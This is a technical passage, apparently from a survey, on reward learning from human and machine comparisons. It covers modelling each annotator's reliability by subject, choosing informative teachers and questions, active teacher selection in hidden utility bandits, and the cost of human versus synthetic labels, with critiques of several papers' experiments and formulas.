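Zhang and Kashima then tested versions of the model with parts removed on two games. On Seaquest, leaving out the other answers made little difference, but leaving out the reward model's prediction as well made the results much worse. On Breakout, the version with neither input slightly outperformed the full model. That version uses only the teacher's identity and is equivalent to Crowd-BT. They suggest it did well there because a simpler model overfits less.

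These results provide little evidence about specialists. Each simulated annotator was equally accurate on every question, so there were no specialties for the model to detect. A specialty would also be hard to detect because the model's reliability network receives the other answers and the predicted preference, but no description of the question. It therefore can't learn directly that a particular teacher is good at judging law.

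### Learning expertise from the question itself

*Improving reward learning by estimating annotator expertise* (Czempin, Freedman and colleagues, 2025) gives each teacher a β that depends on the situation in which the choice arises. The paper was presented at the RSS workshop *Continual Robot Learning from Humans*, which takes papers of two to six pages. According to Hosseini and colleagues, the method learns a neural network reward and the teachers' expertise together.

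The setting is an offline contextual bandit. "Offline" means that the learner works from a fixed set of answers. In a contextual bandit, the system sees a situation and makes one choice, which doesn't affect the situations it meets later. A chatbot that answers unrelated questions, one reply each, is roughly of this kind. The formula for teacher k in situation s is

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β_k(s) × (R(i) − R(j))))

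Suppose Lena has a β of 3 on legal questions and Omar has 0.5. When two legal answers differ in reward by 1, Lena picks the better one 95% of the time and Omar 62%. The formula also allows their β values to be swapped on medical questions, which would be impossible with a single β per teacher.

Letting β depend on the situation makes the ambiguity of scale worse. If both options in a comparison always belong to the same situation, the learner could halve every reward gap on legal questions and double Lena's and Omar's β there, without changing anything in medicine, and all its predictions would stay the same. The learner can tell from the comparisons that Lena is six times as sharp as Omar on legal questions, but not whether both are good judges or the legal answers differ a lot in quality. This doesn't affect the order of the legal answers, but it matters when a system has to weigh a legal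 mistake against a medical one.

If β could be negative, each subject would also have its own ambiguity of sign. The learned reward could be correct for medicine and reversed for law, so each subject would need its own reliable majority or its own gold question. Czempin and colleagues avoid this by assuming that no teacher is adversarial and restricting expertise to zero or more. The ambiguity of scale remains, because sharing one neural network across all situations may link the subjects but doesn't guarantee that their scales match.

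Czempin and colleagues also use a trusted validation subset, a set of comparisons whose answers the developer has reason to believe. They use it to choose between checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. A good fit to the teachers' answers doesn't identify the best checkpoint, because later checkpoints usually fit those answers better, including the mistakes.

A trusted subset of this kind serves a similar purpose to gold questions, and it also has to cover the right subjects. Suppose it contains 100 comparisons, ten from each of ten subjects, and a checkpoint gets 80% of them right. If the checkpoint were reduced to guessing in one subject, its expected score would fall by only three percentage points. The typical sampling error is four points, so a developer looking at the total could easily miss the failure. Checking each subject separately doesn't solve this,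 because a score based on ten comparisons has a typical error of about 13 points.

### Twenty teachers and ten subjects

A learner that estimates a separate reliability for each teacher in each subject needs many answers. With 20 teachers and ten subjects, it must estimate 200 reliabilities. If each teacher answers 20 gold questions per subject, the learner needs 4,000 answers, and each estimate is still rough. Halving the typical error takes 16,000 answers. Estimating one overall reliability per teacher, with 20 questions each, takes only 400 answers.

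The learner can reduce these numbers by using what it knows about one teacher or subject to estimate another:

| What the learner estimates | Numbers to estimate | What it presumes |
|---|---|---|
| A reliability for each teacher in each subject | 200 | Nothing about how the reliabilities are related |
| Two abilities per teacher, and how much each subject draws on them | At most 60 | Two underlying skills explain all differences in expertise |
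| A reliability for each of four professions in each subject | 40 | Members of a profession are equally reliable |
| One ability per teacher and one easiness per subject | 30 | The best teacher in one subject is the best in all |

The last option needs about 600 answers instead of 4,000, at 20 answers per number, but like GLAD, it cannot represent specialists. The other two shortcuts can represent some specialists. For instance, a model with two abilities might capture quantitative and verbal skill but would miss someone who knows only maritime law. Grouping people by profession would treat a careless doctor like any other doctor.

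A neural network that estimates β from a question's content also shares information between questions, because it gives similar questions similar values. This assumes that questions the network treats as similar are equally hard for the teacher. But Faye's colleagues may get one question about drug interactions right and another wrong, even when the two use almost the same words.

Another approach keeps all 200 reliabilities but pulls each one towards a common value, strongly when there are few answers and weakly when there are many. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for how well AI systems understand emotion, does this with human judges. It estimates a separate η for each combination of annotator, emotional dimension and perspective (the emotion the material expresses or the one it evokes). At full strength, its prior has about the same effect as adding nine imaginary right answers and one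 imaginary wrong one to the data for each estimate. An annotator who got all three of their real questions wrong would have an estimated accuracy of 9/13, or 69%. After 100 real answers, 60 of them right, the estimate would be 69/110, or 63%, much closer to the observed 60%.

A prior like this assumes that most annotators are good. Empirical Bayes instead estimates the common value, and how far people differ from it, from the answers themselves. Raj's *PEBS* (2026) does this for differences in how people use a rating scale. It estimates each person's habits from some of their ratings and moves those estimates towards the population average. On the PRISM dataset, its error in predicting a person's other ratings was 8.58% lower than that of a correction fitted to the whole population. This result concerns rating habits, not expertise, but the same calculation could apply to a table of reliabilities.

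Pulling a teacher's accuracy estimates for different subjects together is most likely to go wrong for a rare specialist. Suppose a lawyer answers 95% of legal questions correctly and 70% of all others. The learner has many of her answers on other subjects but only five on law, all correct. If it counts her average on other subjects as ten extra answers, it estimates her accuracy in law at (7 + 5)/15, or 80%, which corresponds to a weight of 1.39. A generalist with a well-established accuracy of 85% in every subject has a weight of 1.73, so the learner follows the generalist when the two disagree about law. Once the lawyer has answered 40 legal questions, 38 of them correctly, her estimated accuracy reaches 90% and her weight 2.20, so the learner follows her instead. But if the learner sends legal questions to whoever currently looks best, it may never ask her that many.

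## Which teacher's answer tells the learner most

The most reliable teacher isn't always the most informative one, so always asking whoever currently looks best has a drawback besides neglecting specialists like the lawyer. The learner gains nothing from an answer it could have predicted. Barnett and colleagues therefore choose teachers by value of information, the improvement in its beliefs that the learner expects from one more answer. Their paper, presented at a workshop in February 2023, is early work and assumes that the learner already knows every teacher's β.

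The learner starts with a belief over rewards, meaning a probability for every reward function it considers possible. It draws a question at random and then does three calculations for each teacher:

1. It uses its current belief to calculate how likely the teacher is to choose each option.
2. For each possible answer, it works out what it would believe afterwards. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies the probability of each reward function by the probability that the Boltzmann formula gives to that answer under that reward. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
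3. It estimates the error that would remain after each answer and averages these errors, giving more weight to likelier answers.

The learner asks the teacher with the smallest expected error, updates its belief with the answer and goes on to the next question. It plans only one answer ahead and ignores what each teacher charges.

Barnett and colleagues measure error in two ways. Mean squared error is the average squared distance between the rewards in the belief and the true rewards. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the belief assigns to the true rewards. They reject a measure common in research on choosing questions, which counts how much of the belief an answer would rule out. A teacher with a higher β rules out more, but the remaining belief isn't necessarily more accurate.

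### Why a mistake can be informative

Suppose the learner knows that A is better than B, but gives reward gaps of 1 and 4 equal probability. The table shows what it would learn from one answer. The last column gives the expected drop in log loss, in bits. One bit is the drop from learning how a fair coin landed.

| Teacher's β | Chance that the teacher picks B | Probability of a gap of 4 if the teacher picks A | Probability of a gap of 4 if the teacher picks B | Expected information |
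|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44% | 53% | 46% | 0.004 bits |
| 1 | 14% | 57% | 6% | 0.11 bits |
| 3 | 2% | 51% | 0.01% | 0.02 bits |
| 10 | 0.002% | 50% | almost 0% | 0.00002 bits |

The teacher with a β of 10 will almost certainly pick A whether the gap is 1 or 4, so the learner gains almost nothing by asking. The teacher with a β of 0.1 makes many mistakes, but nearly as many with a gap of 4 as with a gap of 1. A β of 1 is close to the best possible value here. This teacher picks B 27% of the time if the gap is 1 and only 2% of the time if it is 4, so a single mistake is strong evidence for the smaller gap.

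If the learner doesn't know which option is better, it should ask the teacher with the highest β. When gaps of 1 and −1 are equally likely, one answer gives 0.002 bits of information if the teacher's β is 0.1, 0.16 bits if it is 1, and 0.999 bits if it is 10. For bell-shaped beliefs about the gap, Barnett and colleagues found that a high β was best when the belief was wide or centred on zero, and a lower β was best when it was narrow and mostly on one side of zero.

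To weigh risks, a learner needs to know how much better one outcome is than another, as in the earlier choice between a certain loss and a gamble. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) includes a choice between a safe action with a reward of 0 and a risky one that wins half the time and otherwise gets −10. A teacher who makes no mistakes ranks winning above safety, and safety above losing, whether a win is worth 5 or 20. But the risky action is only worth taking if a win is worth more than 10.

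The learner could find out the size in other ways. It could ask a teacher to compare the safe outcome with the gamble itself, and even an error-free answer would then show whether a win is worth more than 10. It could also ask for ratings. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) points out that a rating out of 100 can hold more detail than a choice between two options, but reports that ratings were often much noisier.

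Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, prove an extreme version of the result. In some problems with two options, a perfectly rational person's behaviour carries no information about the reward, while a Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour determines it completely. But their proof assumes that the learner knows the person's exact choice probabilities, which would take an unlimited number of answers to establish.

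### Right 92% of the time

How many mistakes should the ideal teacher make? Statisticians use Fisher information to measure how precisely an observation can pin down an unknown number. If g is the reward gap and P is the probability that the teacher picks the better option, the Fisher information in one answer is

(dP/dg)² / (P(1 − P))

The top of the fraction is large if a small change in the gap changes the teacher's choices a lot. The bottom is the random variation in a single answer. In the Boltzmann formula, dP/dg is βP(1 − P), so the fraction simplifies to

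β² P(1 − P)

A higher β increases β² but also moves P closer to 1, which shrinks P(1 − P). For a given gap g, a teacher's answer is most informative when βg × tanh(βg/2) = 2, or βg ≈ 2.4. A teacher with that β is right about 92% of the time.

With n answers, the typical error in the estimated gap is roughly 1 divided by the square root of n times the Fisher information. The table uses this to calculate how many answers the learner needs before its typical error is 10% of the gap:

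| β × gap | Teacher is right | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 10,100 |
| 1 | 73% | 510 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 230 |
| 5 | 99% | 600 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 22,000 |

The ideal β is therefore 2.4 for a gap of 1 and 0.6 for a gap of 4. In the earlier example, where the learner can't tell which gap is right, the best value lies between the two. The learner needs only a rough estimate of the gap to apply the rule, because even with a teacher who is right 73% of the time, it needs just over twice as many answers as with the ideal teacher.

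### Recommending restaurants

Barnett and colleagues prove that the learner's belief converges on the true reward as the number of random questions grows, provided that every teacher has a positive, finite β and the initial belief doesn't rule out the true reward. On average, each answer shifts the odds towards the true reward and away from any reward that predicts different choices. Answers from a teacher with a β of 0 don't shift the odds, because every reward predicts a coin flip. With an infinite β, all rewards that put the options in the same order predict the same choices, so the learner cannot tell them apart.

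The researchers tested their method on 21 simulated teachers, with βs evenly spaced from 0 to 4, who compared restaurants. The reward was a weighted sum of a restaurant's cleanliness, spiciness and whether it was vegan-friendly, and the learner had to find the three weights, each between −10 and 10. Over 100 runs of 100 questions each, choosing teachers by value of information produced smaller errors than choosing them at random, always asking the teacher with the highest β, or always asking one with a β of 1. The most informative β began high and fell during training, because the learner mainly needed to find out first which restaurants were better, and later by how much.

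The set-up strongly favours less rational teachers. Cleanliness and spiciness run from 1 to 10, so two random restaurants typically differ in reward by about 30. With that gap, even a teacher with a β of 0.2, the lowest nonzero value in the group, is right more than 99% of the time. Most of the teachers were therefore too accurate to make informative mistakes, except on unusually close pairs.

Barnett and colleagues also measured how far the learned weights were from the true ones, rather than how good the recommendations were. Error-free answers about many different pairs can reveal the ratios between the weights, but not their overall size. Doubling all three weights wouldn't change which restaurant is best, so part of the method's advantage may come from learning their overall size, which this recommender doesn't need.

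### Mistakes with other causes

The learner can infer the size of a gap from mistakes only if they follow the assumed curve with the assumed β. A wrong β gives a wrong gap, and lapses of attention can distort the result even when β is correct. Suppose the true gap is 4 and a teacher clicks at random on 4% of questions, but the learner doesn't allow for lapses:

| Teacher's β | Right without lapses | Right with lapses | Gap the learner infers |
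|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 92% | 90% | 3.7 |
| 1 | 98% | 96% | 3.3 |
| 3 | over 99.99% | 98% | 1.3 |

The teacher with a β of 3 makes mistakes almost only through inattention, and the learner misreads these as a sign that the options are close. The learner would infer the same gap of 1.3 if the true gap were 10. The teacher with a β of 0.6 makes enough real errors of judgement that the lapses hardly matter. A learner that knew about the lapses could correct for them. The ideal βg would then be about 2.2, and the best available answer would carry about a fifth less information than without lapses.

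Bias can entirely remove the link between mistakes and gaps. A teacher who favours long responses makes most of their mistakes when the worse response is longer, so their error rate partly reflects length. Chan and colleagues studied biases such as optimism and short-sightedness in simulated people who demonstrated a task instead of comparing options. In one driving simulation, the learner had to work out which of four possible rewards a driver was following. A driver who planned three steps ahead revealed about half the information needed to identify the reward, while one who planned seven steps ahead revealed almost none. The short-sighted driver left the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to them, but the other merged into traffic regardless of their reward.

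The learner benefited from such biases only if it modelled them. When Chan and colleagues had it assume that biased people were Boltzmann-rational, it could end up with worse beliefs than if it had ignored their behaviour. In many cases, it did better than under this assumption even if it knew only the type of bias and not its exact strength.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, examine how accurate a model of people has to be to infer a reward from their demonstrations. They show that when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the model can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. The proof relies on a contrived person who departs from the model at exactly the actions that appear in the data.

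Their encouraging result rules out such cases by assuming that the log probability of each action, as a function of the reward, curves downwards by at least some amount c everywhere. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most 2/c times the average difference between the model and the person's real behaviour, measured by KL divergence.

We can apply the same idea to a Boltzmann teacher's comparisons. If a single reward gap is the only unknown, the curvature is β²P(1 − P), which is also the Fisher information. It is close to zero for a teacher who is almost never wrong, so the bound allows large errors in the reward even if the model is only slightly off. This fits the example of lapses, where the same small fault in the model did far more damage with the sharpest teacher.

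Hong and colleagues also tested a learner on demonstrations from ten people who played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner had to infer the pad's position from their play, and its error shrank as the researchers made its model of the players more accurate. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one game in which the learner had to infer only one number.

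It may also not carry over to comparisons, because carelessness affects them differently from demonstrations. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) explains that a careless demonstrator can end up choosing any of many mediocre actions. A comparison between two extreme options leaves those actions out.

### Choosing the question and the teacher together

Barnett and colleagues' learner had to find a suitable teacher for whatever question it drew. Sharp teachers regain much of their advantage if the learner can choose the question too. The table gives the Fisher information in one answer for two teachers and two questions:

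| Teacher | Reward gap of 0.5 | Reward gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| β = 3 | 1.34 | 0.00006 |

If the learner can only ask about the pair with the wide gap, it should ask the less rational teacher. But it gains almost 50 times as much information by asking the more rational teacher about the close pair. This helps only if the close pair depends on the same unknowns. For example, to learn how much cleanliness matters, the learner could ask the teacher to compare two restaurants, one slightly cleaner and the other slightly spicier.

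Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developed a method that chooses both at once. Each teacher has a separate β for each category of question, and the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features. At every step, the learner gives each combination of question and teacher a score equivalent to

β² P(1 − P) × variance

where the variance measures how uncertain the learner is about that question's reward gap. It asks the combination with the highest score and then re-estimates the weights. Each choice is the one expected to shrink the region of plausible weights the most, a principle that statisticians call D-optimal design.

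Chen, Jiao and Lin (2016) had already chosen pairs of items and crowdworkers together, in *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing*, to rank the items on a limited budget. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) describes another common approach, which rates the question and the annotator separately and multiplies the two ratings. For any given question, the product is always highest for the annotator with the highest rating. Liu and colleagues' score can be highest for someone else, because P depends on the question and the teacher together.

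They prove that the most rational teacher is not necessarily the most informative, and suggest that developers shouldn't rely only on lawyers and judges for legal questions. This advice makes sense if the available questions are so easy that lawyers almost never get them wrong. If less clear-cut legal questions are available, it may be better to give those to the lawyers.

The researchers tested the method with 20 simulated teachers, whose βs ranged from 0 to 2, and 10,000 possible questions. The table shows the average distance between the learned and true weights after 1,000 answers:

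| What the learner chose | Average error |
|---|---|
| Question and teacher | 1.25 |
| Question only | 1.48 |
| Teacher only | 2.16 |
| Neither | 3.30 |

Choosing the question helped more than choosing the teacher, and choosing both helped most. However, no method in the comparison always asked the most rational teacher, so the test doesn't show that a less rational one can be more informative. The simulation was also poorly suited to testing this, because the most rational teacher was nearly always the most informative. A typical reward gap was only about 0.25, and for any gap below 1.2 the ideal β is above 2, the highest value a teacher could have.

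Liu and colleagues also tested what happens when the learner has the wrong βs. They added a random amount to each β, up to 3 in the most extreme test, and report that the results stayed stable. But every error was an overestimate, and as they describe the test, the wrong values affected only the choice of question and teacher. A learner that also used wrong βs to interpret the answers could do much worse.

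### Tests on people's answers

To test the learner on human judgements, Liu and colleagues constructed 42,306 comparisons from the ratings in PRISM. They sorted the annotators into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics, estimated a β for each group on each topic, and let the learner select 5,000 answers. They then used the learned reward to pick the best of the two to four responses to each question and looked up the score a person had given that response. Depending on how many answers the learner selected at a time, the average score was 69.7 or 69.8, compared with 68.7 or 69.3 when it selected them at random.

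The researchers report that these differences are statistically significant, but each is one point or less. Choosing only the questions gave 68.4 in both settings, worse than random selection. The budget of 5,000 answers also excludes the existing answers that the researchers used to estimate the βs beforehand. To fix the scale, they set every group's β to 1 on one topic, which assumes that all 14 groups are equally reliable on it.

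A newer paper, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), compares several methods for actively choosing questions, mostly with simulated answers. With crowdsourced judgements, none of the methods did better than the same method with random questions, and none learned the rewards well. The paper's own method is designed for a single annotator, and the paper leaves extending it to several for future work. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether modelling the annotators separately would have helped.

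One obstacle is that these methods depend on the learner's estimate of its own uncertainty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind the technique, describes calculating this uncertainty correctly as a largely unsolved problem when annotators differ and earlier answers determine the next question.

Choosing teachers by how informative their answers are also affects whose judgements the learner collects. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) contrasts methods for finding the most suitable annotator for an informative question with one meant to represent the range of interpretations in the population. The learner can safely ignore representation and ask whoever is most informative if all teachers share one reward. When their rewards differ, it may learn mainly what the most informative teachers want.

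## Deciding when to ask, and when an expert is worth the price

Liu and colleagues give their learner a budget of answers, as if every teacher charged the same. A lawyer charges more than a student, so a learner that pays its teachers has to compare how much information it gets from each of them per dollar. The comparison is easiest when only the direction of a preference matters and both options are equally likely to be better. An answer from a teacher who is right with probability p then carries

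1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information:

| Teacher is right | Information in one answer | Value relative to a teacher who is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.007 bits | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.03 bits | 1 |
| 75% | 0.19 bits | 6.5 |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 18 |
| 99% | 0.92 bits | 32 |

A teacher who is right 90% of the time is therefore worth up to about 18 times the price of one who is right 60% of the time. In Mercor's pay figures, licensed professionals earn between 3 and 17 times as much per hour as contractors who do simple tasks. If both take the same time to answer, the professional is worth the money in this example. But if the contractor is right 75% of the time, the professional is worth only 2.8 times as much, and is probably too expensive.

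The result depends heavily on the weaker teacher's accuracy. If that accuracy is 55% instead of 60%, the better teacher is worth 73 times as much as the weaker one, and if it is 65%, only 8 times. Twenty gold questions are too few to distinguish these cases, because a score from 20 questions is typically off by about 11 percentage points.

The figure of 18 also applies only when each answer goes to a new question. If a developer needs one particular question answered with 90% accuracy, the better teacher is worth about 40 times the price of a weaker one, because it takes a majority vote of about 40 weaker teachers to do as well. If the weaker teachers share a mistake, no number of them is enough.

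The rule also fails when the size of a reward gap matters as well as its direction. For measuring the size, a near-perfect teacher can be worth only about a hundredth of the price of a teacher who is right 92% of the time.

Information also has no value if it can't change a decision. Suppose a learner is 95% sure that A is better than B and asks a teacher who is right 90% of the time. If the teacher picks B, the learner is still 68% sure of A, so it chooses A whatever the teacher says. The answer is useful only if the learner may ask again.

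### The hidden utility bandit

A learner deciding whether to ask a teacher has to weigh the price of an answer against the reward it could earn by acting on its current beliefs. Freedman and colleagues formalise this choice as the hidden utility bandit. In an ordinary bandit problem, named after slot machines, a player repeatedly chooses between arms and sees the reward from each choice. In a hidden utility bandit, the player earns the reward without seeing it and can learn its value only by asking a teacher.

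Their main example is a system that recommends conferences to a doctoral student who wants relevant papers. There are three types of paper, with invented relevance scores of 8 for applications, 5 for benchmarks and 1 for theory. The system knows neither the scores nor how many papers of each type a conference publishes:

| Conference | Applications | Benchmarks | Theory | Average relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
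| ICLR | 80% | 0% | 20% | 6.6 |
| ICML | 20% | 80% | 0% | 5.6 |
| AAAI | 20% | 20% | 60% | 3.2 |

Each day the system either recommends a conference or asks one of three professors to compare two randomly chosen types of paper. When it recommends a conference, it sees the type of paper the student gets but not how relevant the paper is. The professors share one reward function and have βs of 0, 0.01 and 50. They charge nothing in this example, but the student gets no paper on a day when the system asks.

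The system tries to maximise its total discounted reward, minus any fees. In the experiments, reward at each step counts 1% less than at the step before. Suppose the system would otherwise recommend ICML papers for good. If it asks a question today, it forgoes recommending a paper with a relevance of 5.6. Switching to ICLR would gain 1 a day from tomorrow, or 99 in total after discounting. The question is therefore worth asking if it has at least a 5.7% chance of leading to that switch. If only six days remained, including today, the question would never be worth asking, because switching could gain at most 5, less than the 5.6 forgone.

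### Planning by simulation

To solve the problem, Freedman and colleagues convert it into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of repeated decisions in which the decision-maker can't see everything that matters:

| Part of the POMDP | In the example |
|---|---|
| Hidden state | The relevance scores and each conference's mix of papers |
| Actions | Recommending one of three conferences or asking one of three professors |
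| Observations | The type of paper, or the professor's choice |
| Reward | The conference's average relevance, or minus the professor's fee |

The hidden state never changes, so the only thing that changes from day to day is the learner's belief about it. This makes the problem easier than most POMDPs, though an exact solution is still usually out of reach. Active Teacher Selection (ATS), the researchers' method, finds an approximate one with a planning algorithm called POMCPOW. Every day it goes through four steps:

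1. The learner draws a possible world from its belief, with specific relevance scores and a specific mix of papers for each conference.
2. It simulates a series of actions in that world, including the papers and answers it would see and how it would respond to them.
3. After a fixed number of simulated steps, it estimates the remaining reward by assuming that it will always recommend whichever conference then looks best.
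4. It repeats the simulation many times, takes the action with the highest estimated total and updates its belief with what it observes.

Looking several answers ahead matters when one answer can't change a decision but three might. In that case, a learner that looked only one answer ahead and counted only reward would never ask the first question. Barnett and colleagues' one-step method would still ask, but only because it ignores the reward the learner gives up by asking.

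As the number of simulations per step grows, ATS's choice of action converges to the best one given its belief. Freedman and colleagues give no guarantee for a limited number of simulations, so the support for the method comes from their experiments.

### The experiments with conferences

They tested ATS on 20 versions of the conference problem with different relevance scores and mixes of papers, and ran each version 25 times for 1,000 steps. They compared it with learners that follow a fixed schedule, as most RLHF systems do. These learners choose at random between recommending and asking for the first 50, 100 or 200 steps, then estimate the scores and always recommend the conference that looks best.

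ATS earned the highest discounted reward and learned the relevance scores most accurately. Both ATS and the fixed schedules recommended the best conference in between a half and two thirds of all steps, about three times as often as a learner that chose randomly among all six actions and about twice as often as one that recommended conferences at random. ATS asked fewer questions at the start but kept asking occasionally throughout.

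The researchers attribute the difference to ATS's freedom to decide when to ask, but the fixed schedules also had a much worse teacher. They inferred the scores from the answers of the professor with a β of 0.01, who is right only about 52% of the time even on the largest gap in the example. With 200 steps, half spent on questions, each of the three pairs gets about 33 answers, so the typical error in an inferred gap is about 35, while the largest true gap is 7. The paper's pseudocode makes this worse by spreading the questions over all three professors but using only one professor's answers.

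The paper reports that the fixed schedules usually find the best conference, but it is hard to see how they could from such answers. A fairer comparison would let them ask the accurate professor, who could rank the three types in about three answers. Their formula would need to change first, because it infers an infinite gap when a professor always gives the same answer.

Another experiment isolates the choice of teacher more cleanly. One version of ATS could pick the professor, while the other could only decide when to ask and got a professor at random. The version that could choose earned more throughout, while the other recommended all three conferences about equally often. This is good evidence that choosing matters when one teacher is nearly perfect and the other two are guessing or almost guessing, since picking at random wastes two thirds of the questions. The benefit would probably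 be smaller with teachers of more similar ability.

The researchers also set the professors' fees in the ratio 1 to 2 to 3 and scaled them up. As fees rose, ATS asked fewer questions and took longer to find the best conference, but its total reward fell only slightly.

### A noisy professor's tiny advantage

Freedman and colleagues also use the conference example to argue that a noisy teacher can be more informative than an accurate one. ICLR is better than ICML only if applications score above 6.33. Suppose the learner knows the other scores and the mixes of papers, and must find out whether applications score 8 or 6. The accurate professor prefers applications to benchmarks either way, so asking that professor doesn't help. The professor with a β of 0.01 picks applications 50.75% of the time if they score 8 and 50.25% if they score 6, so this professor's answers give some evidence about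 the score.

That difference is real but tiny. If both scores are equally likely, one answer from the noisy professor gives the learner about 0.00002 bits of information. The learner would need roughly 66,000 answers to tell the two cases apart with 90% accuracy, but the experiments last only 1,000 steps. A professor with a β of 1 would give about 4,000 times as much information per answer. The general point about noisy teachers holds, but this professor is too noisy to illustrate it.

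### Choosing a COVID-19 test

The second application has real prices. A simulated trial compares two COVID-19 vaccines with no vaccine, and the teachers are three tests of different accuracy. At each step the learner either treats a patient with one of the three options or pays for a test:

| Test | β | Price | Cost in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom survey | 0.36 | $1.20 | 0.006 |
| Antigen test | 1.32 | $42 | 0.21 |
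| PCR test | 2.54 | $62 | 0.31 |

The survey's price is the US federal minimum wage for ten minutes of a patient's time. The vaccines are fictional. Vaccine A has an average reward of 7.5 per step, compared with 5.75 for vaccine B and 5.0 for no vaccine.

The fees are too low for price to matter much. The paper describes scaling the dollar prices by 0.05, but the printed costs are the prices multiplied by 0.005. A test costs at most 0.31, and it uses up a step that would have earned at least 5.0. A PCR test costs about 52 times as much as a survey in dollars, but only about 6% more once the lost reward is included. The learner therefore has little reason to consider the cheaper tests.

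ATS found the best vaccine with relatively few tests. The fixed schedules also found it but tested too much. A policy that treated patients at random and never tested earned slightly more than ATS, although it never learned which vaccine was best. Freedman and colleagues suggest that it benefited from avoiding high testing costs, but the fees alone can't explain the difference. Random treatment earns an average of 6.1 per step, compared with 7.5 for always giving vaccine A. Even if ATS had given vaccine A whenever it wasn't testing, it would have fallen behind random treatment only if it tested on about 18% of steps, weighted by the discount. Most of ATS's loss must therefore come from steps spent on testing or on worse treatments.

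The researchers argue that ATS was the only method that achieved both goals of finding the best vaccine and reducing infections during the trial. But the hidden utility bandit measures only discounted reward, and the policy that learned nothing earned the most of it. Real trials are justified mainly by the benefit to people who receive the vaccine afterwards. A version of the problem that included this benefit would give the learner a much stronger reason to test.

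### How many questions the learner needs

Freedman and colleagues give two formulas for the number of questions a learner needs, but neither works as printed. In both, p is the lowest accuracy of any teacher on any pair and κ is the confidence the developer wants. According to the first formula, a learner that requires r correct answers needs at most

r(1 − p) / (pκ)

questions. With r at 100 and p at 0.75, the formula gives 67 questions for 50% confidence and only 35 for 95%. The number should rise with confidence, and no one can get 100 correct answers from 35 questions.

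The proof looks at the probability of needing one exact number of questions, when it should look at the probability of needing more than that number. It also counts only the wrong answers. Correcting both mistakes with the same mathematical tool, Markov's inequality, gives

r + r(1 − p) / (p(1 − κ))

or 767 questions for 95% confidence. This is a valid upper limit but a very loose one, since about 145 questions are enough.

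The second formula is supposed to give the minimum number of questions needed to get at least one correct answer about every pair of N items:

(N(N − 1) / 2) × ln(κ/p) / ln(1 − p)

The proof divides an inequality by ln(1 − p) without reversing it, even though ln(1 − p) is negative. For three items, with p = 0.75 and κ = 0.95, the resulting minimum is about −0.5 questions. Asking three questions about each pair, nine in all, actually gives a 95% chance of at least one correct answer about every pair. The learner still wouldn't know which answers were correct, so even a corrected formula wouldn't give the number of questions needed to learn the rewards.

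### What stops the method from scaling

ATS tracks a probability for each combination of rewards and arms it considers possible, and Freedman and colleagues name this as the main obstacle to using it on larger problems. If each type of paper can have any of ten relevance scores, three types give 1,000 possible reward functions and ten types give 10 billion. Even the vaccine problem had five times as many states as the conference problem, because it needed finer steps. The planner works with a sample of the possibilities, which helps but doesn't remove the limit. The learner could also estimate each teacher's β as it learns, but this would enlarge the problem further. The researchers instead estimate β beforehand from comparisons of a common pair.

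A chatbot's reward comes from a neural network with too many parameters to list every possibility, so ATS would need an approximate belief, for example from several networks trained on the same data. The researchers call this a significant engineering challenge. They also chose problems where learning the reward is harder than acting on it, whereas both are hard when training a language model. They suggest that developers could still use the framework to design simpler rules for choosing teachers. They also warn that biased estimates of β could exclude some groups of people.

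### Human labels and machine labels

Chatbot developers already use simpler rules to choose between people and language models as teachers. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a human comparison costs about $1.30. Its synthetic comparisons, in which language models wrote and judged the texts, cost about one cent each for general helpfulness and two cents for summaries.

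If a human answer costs 130 times as much as a machine's, even a perfect human answer, which carries one bit of information, provides more information per dollar only if the machine is right less than about 55% of the time. This calculation assumes that the machine's mistakes are independent, but a single model tends to repeat its mistakes.

Banerjee and colleagues compared different kinds of data at equal cost. They spent between $100 and $1,000 on each kind, and also tried $13,000 of human data, enough for 10,000 comparisons. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on this data. A separate language model then judged how often the trained models' responses beat a set of reference responses.

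Synthetic data produced most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars of spending, then levelled off. One model's win rate on helpfulness fell from 88% to 79% at $1,000. Human comparisons from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 made little difference up to $1,000. At $13,000 they beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models, but on summaries human data never matched synthetic data.

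We would expect this levelling-off if further labels mostly repeat the same judge's views, and the researchers suggest a similar explanation. The same problem appears on a smaller scale in how they spent their money. About 98% of the cost of the helpfulness data came from asking the judge about each pair 32 times, although a single vote matched the majority 92% of the time on average. Repeated votes reduce the judge's random errors but don't correct its consistent ones.

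The experiment compares whole datasets, so it doesn't isolate the value of a human label. The models first learned to imitate the preferred responses, which came from different sources in the human and synthetic data. The $1.30 price is also an estimate based on one older project, though the overall pattern held for prices from $1.00 to $1.60.

Human labels vary in price. Those for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a set of reward models, cost between $0.10 and $0.70 per pair. Fewer than 20 trained annotators worked on the project over about nine months, spending ten seconds to five minutes on each pair.

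### Sending people the hard questions

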